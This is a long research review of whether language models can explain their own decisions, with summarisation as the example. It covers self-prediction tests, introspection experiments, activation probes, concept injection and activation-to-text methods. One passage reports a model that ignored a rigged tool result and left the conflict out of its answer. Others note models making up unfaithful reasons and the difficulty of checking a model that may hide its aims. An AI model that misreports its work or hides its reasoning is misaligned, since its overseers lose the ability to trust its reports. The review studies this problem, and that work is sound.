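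Model size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose steadily from 11.0% for the smallest model to 35.6% for the largest. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from 17.5% to 36.5% between the two smallest models and then levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8%, higher than the more capable Opus 4.5. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size stops mattering beyond a modest level of ability. Letting models reason for longer made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for the user helped observers more than the models' own reasoning did, perhaps because the reasoning was about five times as long and its useful parts were harder to find.

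Even a perfect explanation can't make an inconsistent model fully predictable. To measure this limit, the researchers asked two models the same questions repeatedly and calculated how well an observer would do by always predicting the model's most common answer to each question. The normalised gain would be 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The real observers reached about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall had some cause other than inconsistency.

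Some of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to expect a change too often. Without explanations, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where a model kept its answer, depending on the observer. With explanations, they did so in 12% to 20%. An explanation could have this effect just by making the original answer sound firm. The two most accurate observers, which were less prone to this mistake, gained only about 5 points from the explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. An observer that always predicted no change would be a useful extra comparison.

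### Explanations written by other models

An explanation can also help because it contains good general reasoning. Anyone who explains a diagnosis of diabetes will probably mention high blood sugar, which will help an observer predict how most competent models would judge the next patient. When Nisbett and Bellows asked women how they had judged a job applicant, observers who had never seen the applicant's file guessed much the same reasons.

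Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The table shows normalised gains for the three strongest models in each family.

| Model family | With the model's own explanations | With other models' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
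| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better than the substitutes in every family, by more than chance would explain. But the substitutes achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on who wrote the explanation. The models' own explanations led to at most about one more correct prediction per hundred than the substitutes did.

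One example shows where that advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The new case described someone with more education and more time at the company. All five observers correctly predicted GPT-5.2's answer to this case after reading its own explanation, but all five got it wrong after reading Claude's.

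Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged access. Many of the models had written out reasoning before they answered, and their explanations could draw on that text, which the other models never saw. The Gemma models write no such reasoning but still had a small advantage.

The models may instead have worked out their reasons from scratch. If GPT-5.2 generally rates new employees as the most likely to leave, it would mention length of service even when explaining another model's decision. A stricter test would use substitutes from a model with almost the same general tendencies.

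### Models that predict their own answers

A more direct test of privileged access is whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model with the same information can. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test in *Looking Inward*, using models of that time. They defined introspection as a model correctly reporting a fact about itself that a stronger model could not report even with the first model's training data.

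The researchers asked models about properties of answers the models had not written. For example, a model had to imagine being asked to continue the words "Near the summits of Mount", then give the second letter of its continuation. If it would have written "Fuji", the correct reply was "u". It had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 such questions with the correct replies about itself, and GPT-4o on the same number about Llama. They then tested both models on sets of questions kept out of the training.

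Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted it. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in capability can't explain the result. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. The researchers also trained GPT-4o to answer some questions differently, without teaching it to predict its new answers. Its predictions afterwards matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%).

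Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. In the example, the model would first work out that it would write "Fuji", then pick out the second letter. This would explain why the models did no better on longer answers than guessing the most common reply. They were asked to predict the tone of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. Most summaries are at least as long as a short film review, so this mechanism may not help a model predict what it will leave out.

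The models also had no advantage in predicting outside influences on their own answers. After training, Llama predicted whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o was slightly better at predicting Llama's behavior (76.5%). This task is closer to explaining a summary than the spelling questions are, because it concerns what influences the model. But a model might correctly predict that it would leave out the council and still be unable to explain why.

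### Comparing a model with its near-twins

Llama and GPT-4o are very different models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model may predict itself better than such a different model can, simply because it is more similar to itself. They tested 21 openly available models, including some that differed only in the random seed used in training.

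Grammar was convenient to test because the researchers could measure each model's knowledge of it without asking the model. They took pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, so that one was grammatical and the other was not, and calculated the probability each model assigned to each sentence. They also asked the models which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model.

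Models' replies and their probabilities both usually favored the right sentence, but the two measures didn't agree closely on how strongly a model preferred it. The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded .25, and the replies matched a nearly identical model's probabilities about as well. Once the researchers accounted for how similar the models were, a model's replies predicted its own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

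Song and colleagues found the same pattern when models had to choose the next word in a text. Some of the texts were nonsense or random strings of words, which had no correct next word that could lead different models to agree. They concluded that the models' replies contained information about language but showed no sign of privileged access.

This conflicts with Binder's result less than it seems to. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, and the models did poorly before that training. Song and colleagues tested models without such training and acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently. The low correlations also left little room for an advantage to show up. But Song and colleagues' objection also applies to the more recent work by Mayne and colleagues, who deliberately took substitute explanations from other model families and so can't tell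 whether a very similar model's explanations would have worked as well as the model's own.

### Stating the weights behind a choice

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) tested decisions that are closer to choosing facts for a summary than grammar and spelling are. They trained models to give particular weights to various attributes when making decisions, then asked the models how much weight they had given each one. Suppose a researcher trains a model to choose between flats by giving size a weight of 50%, natural light 30% and ceiling height 20%. If the model has learned to choose this way and then states weights of 45%, 35% and 20%, its report is close to the truth.

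Plunkett and colleagues found that the models could report their weights accurately. Further training in explaining their decisions made the reports more accurate, including reports about decisions the models had not learned in the experiment. A post summarising *Self-Interpretability* contrasts these numerical reports with simpler ones in earlier studies, such as whether a model had learned to seek risks, had used a hint or had a concept injected into its activations.

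Of all the experiments on models, the one by Plunkett and colleagues is the closest to asking how a summariser weighed its facts, such as whether it gave side effects more weight than funding. Psychologists had similarly compared the weights that stockbrokers and clinicians stated with weights recovered by regression, but they had no independent record of how these people really decided. Plunkett and colleagues had trained the weights into the models, so they knew much better what an accurate report would look like.

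A summary is harder to describe in this way. A flat has a known size and ceiling height, but a sentence about knee pain has no ready-made score for relevance or novelty. The choices in a summary also affect one another, because a model that includes the knee pain has fewer words left for the council. A researcher would have to score the facts, vary them independently and estimate the weights from many summaries before she could check the model's explanation against them.

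Accurate weights don't by themselves establish privileged access. The choices used to train the model contain information about the weights, so another model given the same choices might work them out. Nisbett and Wilson's suggestion of asking a stockbroker for his neighbour's weights would make a good control. Memory of the training examples explains the improvement on other decisions less convincingly, but a model might guess many of those weights from general knowledge, since most people choosing a flat care more about its size than its door handles.

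The weights may also describe only what the model does. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes the work of Binder and Plunkett as addressing whether models can describe patterns in their own outputs, and distinguishes this from whether they can describe the internal computations behind those outputs. The same limit applied to the weights recovered from the editor's scores.

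### The dispute over the word "introspection"

Whether any of this counts as introspection depends on the definition. The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish proposed a permissive one, under which a system, conscious or not, introspects if it represents its present mental states and can use that information to guide its behaviour. Comsa and Shanahan, who looked for introspection in language models along similar lines, called this a "lightweight" account.

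Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that this definition leaves out what makes introspection special. In her view, introspection is a source of self-knowledge, so it requires a lasting self. She doubts that a language model has one, because each step of a conversation is processed separately, possibly in a different data centre, and nothing like a person's psychological continuity connects the steps. She compares a model's self-reports to a fictional character's diary, which may be full of soul-searching although the character doesn't exist.

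Zakharova also argues that people who introspect can't be mistaken about whose mental state they are reporting. A woman who notices that she is in pain doesn't need to check that the pain is hers. Language models, by contrast, base their reports on text that could equally support a conclusion about another system. In one of Comsa and Shanahan's experiments, a model estimated its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens. Zakharova thinks it may have inferred the answer from what it had already written, as it could have for anyone's writing. Similarly, a model can read the walking text and its summary and suggest why the summary leaves out the council, whoever wrote it.

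She argues that the lightweight definition is too broad even if neither of these requirements is necessary, because many complex systems monitor and regulate themselves and nobody thinks they introspect.

Zakharova would deny that even a perfectly accurate model introspects if it has no lasting self, so no experiment on accuracy could answer that objection. The claim that models rely on public text is easier to test. Binder's results are some evidence against it, at least for simple questions, because GPT-4o couldn't predict Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did, even with 30,000 examples of that behaviour. But a person who wants to know why the council is missing only needs to know whether the stated reason is the real one, and a report could be faithful even if Zakharova is right that the model isn't introspecting.

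### Predicting the next summary

Most prediction tests use questions with a few possible answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* left summaries for later work because many different summaries can fit the same explanation. If a model's explanation describes names as important, an observer can expect the next summary to contain names but can't predict its exact words.

Limpijankit and colleagues dealt with this by predicting pieces of information instead. They had models summarise news articles and explain in general terms what such a summary should include. GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into items, such as "the key event" and "quotes", and wrote new articles to which the explanation should apply. The original model then summarised those articles. The researchers measured precision, the share of the listed items that appeared in the new summary. If an explanation lists the key event,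 a quotation and a date, and the summary contains only the first two, the precision is 2/3.

With human checking, GPT-4 Turbo's average precision was 0.81 for explanations written before the summary and 0.89 for those written afterwards. In a larger test with automatic checking, scores ranged from 0.66 for Llama 3.3's explanations written after the summary to 0.93 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written before it. The same models scored between 0.46 and 0.66 when they gave medical advice instead of summarising.

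The scores are encouraging, but precision doesn't measure how much the explanations helped with prediction. Almost any news summary mentions the key event, so an observer could predict that without reading an explanation. The instructions encouraged such general statements by telling the models not to reveal the article's topic or any of its details. The measure also counted only what the models said they would include, so it didn't test explanations such as "I leave out funding."

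The researchers also gave a model its earlier explanation when it summarised the new articles, and precision rose to 1.00. They did this to check their method, but the result also shows how strongly a written plan can steer a summary.

A stronger test would borrow the comparisons that Mayne and colleagues used. A model would summarise the walking text and explain what it kept and dropped. It would then summarise other real trial reports in new conversations, each report many times at the same length. Observers would see the walking text, its summary and the new reports, and predict whether most summaries of a new report would include each of its facts. They would then read an explanation and predict again. The figures in this table are invented.

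| What the observers have read | Correct predictions | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and the earlier summary | 70% | – |
| The same, plus another model's explanation | 76% | 20% |
| The same, plus the model's own explanation | 79% | 30% |

In this example, the model's explanation helps, but an explanation from a model that did not write the summary provides two thirds of the benefit. If a near-twin's explanation also brought the observers to 79%, the results would give no reason to think the model has privileged access.

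The choice of facts would matter as much as the choice of models. Observers don't need help to predict that a summary will include the main result, so the test should concentrate on facts that a model might include or leave out, such as funding, side effects and limitations. Those facts should appear at different places in the reports, or observers could do well by assuming that the model tends to include facts from the beginning. A fact that appears in 11 out of 20 summaries is a poor test item, because even someone who knew the model perfectly could predict whether a given summary includes it only slightly more than half the time.

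The same design could test reports about how a model condenses text. If a model reports that it preserves caveats, observers who believe this will expect its next summary to keep the "may" in "may reduce blood pressure". If the model often changed "may reduce" to "reduces", their predictions would be less accurate after reading the explanation.

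## What measurements inside the model add

Prediction tests use only the model's inputs and outputs, so an explanation that passes may describe how the model chose what to keep, or only what it tends to keep. Researchers who can record the model's activations can also look in them for the importance the model gives each part of the source, then test whether the model can report what they find.

### How often each word survives

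In *What Matters to an LLM?*, Zhou and colleagues first measured the observed importance of every word in a source. They asked seven models to summarise each document ten times, in exactly 10 words, 20 words and so on up to 100. The documents were 3,000 news articles, 819 chat conversations and 100 French call-centre conversations, which made 274,330 summaries. The models were two from the Llama family, four from the Qwen2.5 family, and DeepSeek-V3.1.

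A word's importance is the share of the summaries that contain it:

*I*(*u*) = (1/*k*) Σ *c*(*u*, *s*)

Here *u* is the word, *k* is the number of summaries (ten), and *c*(*u*, *s*) is 1 if summary *s* contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model summarises a longer version of the walking text. "Walking" appears in all ten summaries, so it scores 1. "Knee" appears in the six summaries of 50 words or more, so it scores 0.6. "Council" appears only in the 90-word and 100-word summaries, so it scores 0.2.

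About half the scores were 0.1, meaning that the word appeared in a single summary. Only 6% to 8% were 0.8 or higher, mostly for names and main events. But the formula counts exact words, so a summary that says "injured" doesn't raise the scores of "knee" and "pain". Words needed for grammar can also score high, as "le" and "de" did in the French conversations, often reaching at least 0.9.

Models from the same family kept more similar words than models of similar size did. Trienes and colleagues, who measured which questions a summary could answer, found no consistent family effect. This difference in what was measured may explain the different results. If one model writes "hurt" and another writes "injured", both summaries answer a question about side effects, even though the words differ. Models from one family probably share habits of wording, which would affect a count of words but mostly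 not a count of answered questions. The studies also used different texts, and the family effect was clearer for news than for chat. Only two families had more than one model, so the result is also weak evidence for a general rule.

### Attention and importance

Attention weights seem a natural measure of importance because they determine how much each token draws on the others. Each layer of a model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. Zhou and colleagues recorded these weights as the models processed the source, before they generated any text, and added up the attention each word received. They checked how well each head's ranking of the words matched the ranking by survival.

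Their main score was nDCG@10, a measure often used to evaluate search engines. It adds up the importance of a ranking's top ten words, giving lower words less weight, and divides by the total for the best possible ranking. In the usual form, the importance of the word in place *i* is divided by log₂(*i* + 1). If a head ranks "knee" first, "walking" second and "council" third, the total is 0.6/1 + 1/1.58 + 0.2/2 = 1.33. The correct order gives 1.48, so the score is 0.90. Even the reverse of the correct order would score 0.73. Real texts are harder, since the ranking must pick ten words out of about 80 in a conversation or 300 in an article, but a score of 0.7 or 0.8 is still less impressive than a correlation of that size.

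The match was strong for chat and weak for news. On chat, 505 of the 512 heads in the smallest Llama model scored at least 0.5. TextRank, an older program that picks keywords from word statistics, scored 0.54, so 0.5 is not a high score. The best head did much better, as this table for the same model and conversations shows.

| Ranking method | nDCG@10 | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| TextRank | 0.54 | 0.13 |
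| Best attention head | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Probe reading all layers | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The best head was good at finding a few of the most important words but much worse at ranking all the words by importance. Adding up the attention each word receives also favours words near the beginning, because in these models a token can receive attention only from itself and later tokens, so some of the match may reflect word position.

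### Reading importance from activations

A probe doesn't depend on any one attention head. For the six Llama and Qwen models, Zhou and colleagues trained small networks to predict each word's importance from the model's activations for that word, then tested them on held-out documents. They call the probes linear in their introduction, but their experiments used networks with a hidden layer, which can do more of the computation themselves than a linear probe can.

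Probes that used all the layers reached a Spearman correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 for news and 0.58 to 0.74 for chat. So the activations could be used to predict importance even for news, where single attention heads had predicted it poorly. Probes of single layers usually did best in the middle-to-late layers, such as the ninth of 16 in the smallest Llama model. Larger models' activations did not consistently predict importance better.

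A flexible probe can score well without using anything the model has learned. If it can tell words apart, it can learn from the training documents that names are usually kept and "whether" usually isn't. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on models with randomized weights. Probes on these models scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower on nDCG@10 than probes on the real models, which scored around 0.8, and the gap was smaller for the French conversations. The gap is evidence that training added something, but a large part of the real models' score apparently didn't depend on anything they had learned. Neither this control nor TextRank shows how well a probe would do given only each word's position, which would be a strong baseline for news articles.

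Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Suppose a model's middle layers represent the council as an organisation that funds research. Summaries seldom mention such organisations, so a probe could correctly predict that the model will leave out "council". But the model might have dropped the sentence only because it came fourth. To find out, a researcher would have to change the activations that the probe reads and check whether the summary then includes the council. Van Dort and Heuss ran a similar experiment on citations by copying activations between runs. Zhou and colleagues leave this kind of experiment to future work.

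A probe can also read information that the model can't report. The probe gets the activations directly and learns from thousands of correct answers. For the model to report what it considers important, later layers have to turn the same information into words, and training may not have encouraged this. A good probe would therefore be compatible with the poor match that Trienes and colleagues found between ratings and summaries. Their average correlation of 0.33 can't be fairly compared with the probes' 0.58 to 0.74, because the models, texts and units were all different. A fair comparison would require collecting ratings from a model and training a probe on its activations, using the same facts from the same documents.

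### Inserting a concept

A probe lets researchers read a model's activations, but it doesn't show whether the model can read them itself. Lindsey tested this by adding a representation of a concept to a model's activations and asking the model about it. To represent "bread", for instance, he recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average of its activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the difference to the activations at one layer while the model read the question and answered.

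To be counted as correct, the model had to report that it had detected a thought and then name the right concept. The order matters because a model influenced by the bread activations might start writing about bread, then infer from the odd word in its own answer that someone had interfered, as any reader could. If the model reports detecting something before it mentions bread, it can't be relying on its own text.

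Claude Opus 4.1 gave a correct report in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials. That is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is too low for chance to explain the correct reports. The injections didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the reports either. The 20% is a best case, though. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injection.

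The model may invent any details it gives beyond "yes" and the name of the concept. Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense", and Lindsey could not check this description. Random patterns with no known meaning were harder to detect, but at a high strength the model still claimed to detect them in 9 of 100 trials, and it gave them names such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". In those cases, the model may have correctly noticed that something was there but misidentified it.

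Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues also found that a model could detect a planted concept, so the effect doesn't depend on one experiment. Anthropic researchers later found a possible source of the concepts that a model names when none was planted. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, forced Claude Sonnet 4.5 to begin its answer by claiming that it had detected a thought, although they had injected none. The word it was most likely to name was "elephant", which was already prominent in its activations for the question. The report was false, but it still seems to have drawn on something inside the model.

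### Why a detected concept is not a reason

Knowing why a sentence is missing from a summary is much harder than noticing an injected concept. The injection is strong, out of place and still going on while the model answers. Lindsey suggests that the model may have a way to detect activations that differ from what it would expect in the context. When a model leaves the council out of a summary, its activations are ordinary, so such a mechanism would have nothing to detect. The model has also finished the summary by the time someone asks about it.

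The two reports also differ in content. "I detect a thought about bread" describes only what is present, whereas a reason for leaving out the council is a claim about causes. Even a model that could name everything it represented while reading the sentence would still have to work out which of those things led it to leave out the council.

One of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model can get the content right and the cause wrong. Lindsey injected the concept of a forced word into Claude's earlier activations, which led Claude to accept the word as intended. Claude also made up a reason why the word had come to mind, when in fact Lindsey had put it there.

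The same method could test explanations of summaries. A researcher could alter the model's activations as it reads the sentence about the council until its summary mentions the council, then ask the model why it mentioned the council. The researcher would know the cause, just as Nisbett and Wilson knew why students had named Tide. If the model answered that readers need to know who paid for a trial, the answer would be plausible but unfaithful.

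### The part of an activation that reaches words

Gurnee and colleagues asked which of a model's internal representations it can put into words. They built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction in the activations for every word in the model's vocabulary. The idea is to nudge the activations at one layer very slightly and see how far this changes the activations at the final layer, from which the model calculates the scores of possible next words. Averaged over a thousand texts, these effects form a matrix:

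*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

The fraction is the rate at which the final activations *h* at token *t*′ change as the activations at token *t* change. Including later tokens lets the lens also detect concepts that the model might mention further on. If a nudge raises the score of "soccer" by 0.3 in one text, 0.1 in another and 0.2 in a third, its average effect is 0.2. The effect is averaged because a direction that leads to "soccer" in only one text may have another purpose there. The J-space is the researchers' name for the activations they can build from a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25.

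When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model said it. Replacing the soccer direction with the rugby direction made the model say "rugby". To test whether the J-space was special, the researchers split each concept's representation into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

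This result is partly built in, because the researchers defined the J-space by its effect on what the model says. More surprisingly, the other 93% or so contributed almost nothing. When the researchers stopped the rest of the representation from feeding back into the J-space at later layers, even the 5% disappeared. So a model can apparently have plenty of information about a concept in a form that hardly affects its reports.

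Another experiment is closer to the problem of explaining a summary. The researchers gave the model a passage that needed an adjective as its next word. When they asked for the word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" wasn't among the top words in the lens as it read the passage. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" did appear there, and the model answered correctly. The results for past tense were similar. The model used a property of the text in both conditions, but represented the property's name only when the question required it.

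A rule such as "results before funding" could work like this in a summary. The model might follow the rule without representing it in a form it could report, and then produce the right words when someone asks. In the experiment, though, the question came before the passage, so the model could look for the property as it read. A user asks why the council is missing only after the summary is finished, so the model may work out a sensible rule at that point.

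It also matters whether selecting facts for a summary depends on the J-space. According to Anthropic, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts when its J-space was blocked, but it lost more demanding abilities. If leaving out a minor sentence is more like getting the grammar right, a model could do it without producing anything it could report. If it takes deliberate reasoning, the lens might show words such as "irrelevant" or "funding" at the council sentence. Ericsson and Simon held that people can report the intermediate steps of a calculation, and Claude's J-space contained such steps. When Claude was told to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

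The lens has limits as a way of checking explanations. In its basic form it covers only concepts that match a single token, so it could show "irrelevant" but not "irrelevant to the result". Gurnee and colleagues also believe that it captures the reportable part of the model only approximately. Outside scrutiny is at an early stage. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after exchanges with Anthropic that led to changes in the paper before it was finished. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

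### Turning activations into sentences

A list of single words describes a decision poorly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes activations in whole paragraphs, using two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations for one token and writes a description of them. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activations from that description alone.

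The researchers train the two together, rewarding the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

Both errors are squared distances. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. The finished systems reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

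This goal does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each token, and they penalised it for drifting far from that style. This initial training helps the verbaliser describe a text, but does not train it to describe how a model decides what to do with the text.

Evidence suggests that the descriptions can identify activations that affect the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model's next line changed to match the edit.

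In another case, researchers rigged a calculating tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested something the model had left out of its answer, that it had worked out the result in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect the output, supported this account.

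But the descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. False claims remained about as common throughout training, although the reconstructions improved. The researchers could check these claims because they were about the text. They had no comparable error rate for claims about what the model was doing with the text, which are the claims that would matter for explaining a summary.

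### Identifying and explaining

Better reconstruction may not solve this problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish between the part of a description that identifies an activation and the part that explains what the activation does. They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be missing or false without lowering the score.

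Suppose the verbaliser describes the activations at the council sentence as "Text about a city council paying for a medical trial. The model judges this irrelevant to the result." The first sentence gives the reconstructor the topic of the text, and the second gives the explanation a reader wants. If the verbaliser had replaced the second sentence with "The model is running out of space", the reconstruction might be just as good. A worse reconstruction would show only that the new words had caused the reconstructor to produce different activations.

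One could reply, citing the rabbit experiment, that editing a description can change what the model does, so the words must be connected to the process. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words pick out different states, but point out that the model's changed behaviour, not the reconstruction score, revealed what those states do. They also note that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted individual claims to see which ones helped the reconstructor, tested only claims about the text. True claims helped more than false ones, but false claims that were close to the subject helped more than unrelated ones. One would expect this if the score rewards closeness to the right activations and truth helps only because true claims tend to be closer.

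Their argument about the score is convincing, but the descriptions can still be useful as hypotheses, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating them. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice fails where people need the method most, such as when a model may be hiding its aims, because nobody has an independent way to check. Descriptions are easier to check when the model is writing a summary. If, according to a description, the model considers the council irrelevant, a researcher can move the sentence or make the council relevant, then see what the model does.

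She could also test the description against the model's activations, using a method Šekrst and Geld propose. She would change "irrelevant to the result" to "essential to the result", run both versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at the council sentence. If the rewording doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim about relevance. If it does, and the altered model starts naming the council, the activations at least affect whether the model names it. She would still need to try other edits of the same size to the activations, since a large enough disturbance might make the model name the council for an unrelated reason.

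### Whether such text is a self-report

A verbaliser's description isn't really a self-report by the model, because the verbaliser did not write the summary. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model but has been trained differently. It receives the activations for one token at one layer, and usually describes what they contain. Its description is easily mistaken for the model's own account, especially when it says what "the model" is thinking, and Šekrst and Geld cite press reports that the method reveals a model's thoughts. They compare the description to a third person's interpretation in the form of a first-person report.

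They also apply two conditions from earlier work by Šekrst for treating a machine's report as evidence about one of its states. The state must have caused the report, and the report must be about that state. The verbaliser meets the first condition because it writes its description in response to the activations. They think a good reconstruction doesn't show that a claim about what the activations do meets the second, so they would keep such claims separate and mark them as hypotheses until an independent test supports them. An ordinary answer to "Why did you leave out the council?" may fail both conditions, because the model can write it from the source and the summary alone.

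The verbaliser is more like one of the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, except that it has evidence from inside the model whose judgement it is explaining. For comparison, a researcher could collect explanations of the same omissions from the model that wrote the summaries, from another model given only the texts, and from a verbaliser given the activations, then test all three by changing the source. If the verbaliser predicted the effects of the changes better than the other two, the activations would contain information about the reasons for the omissions that was missing from the model's own explanations.
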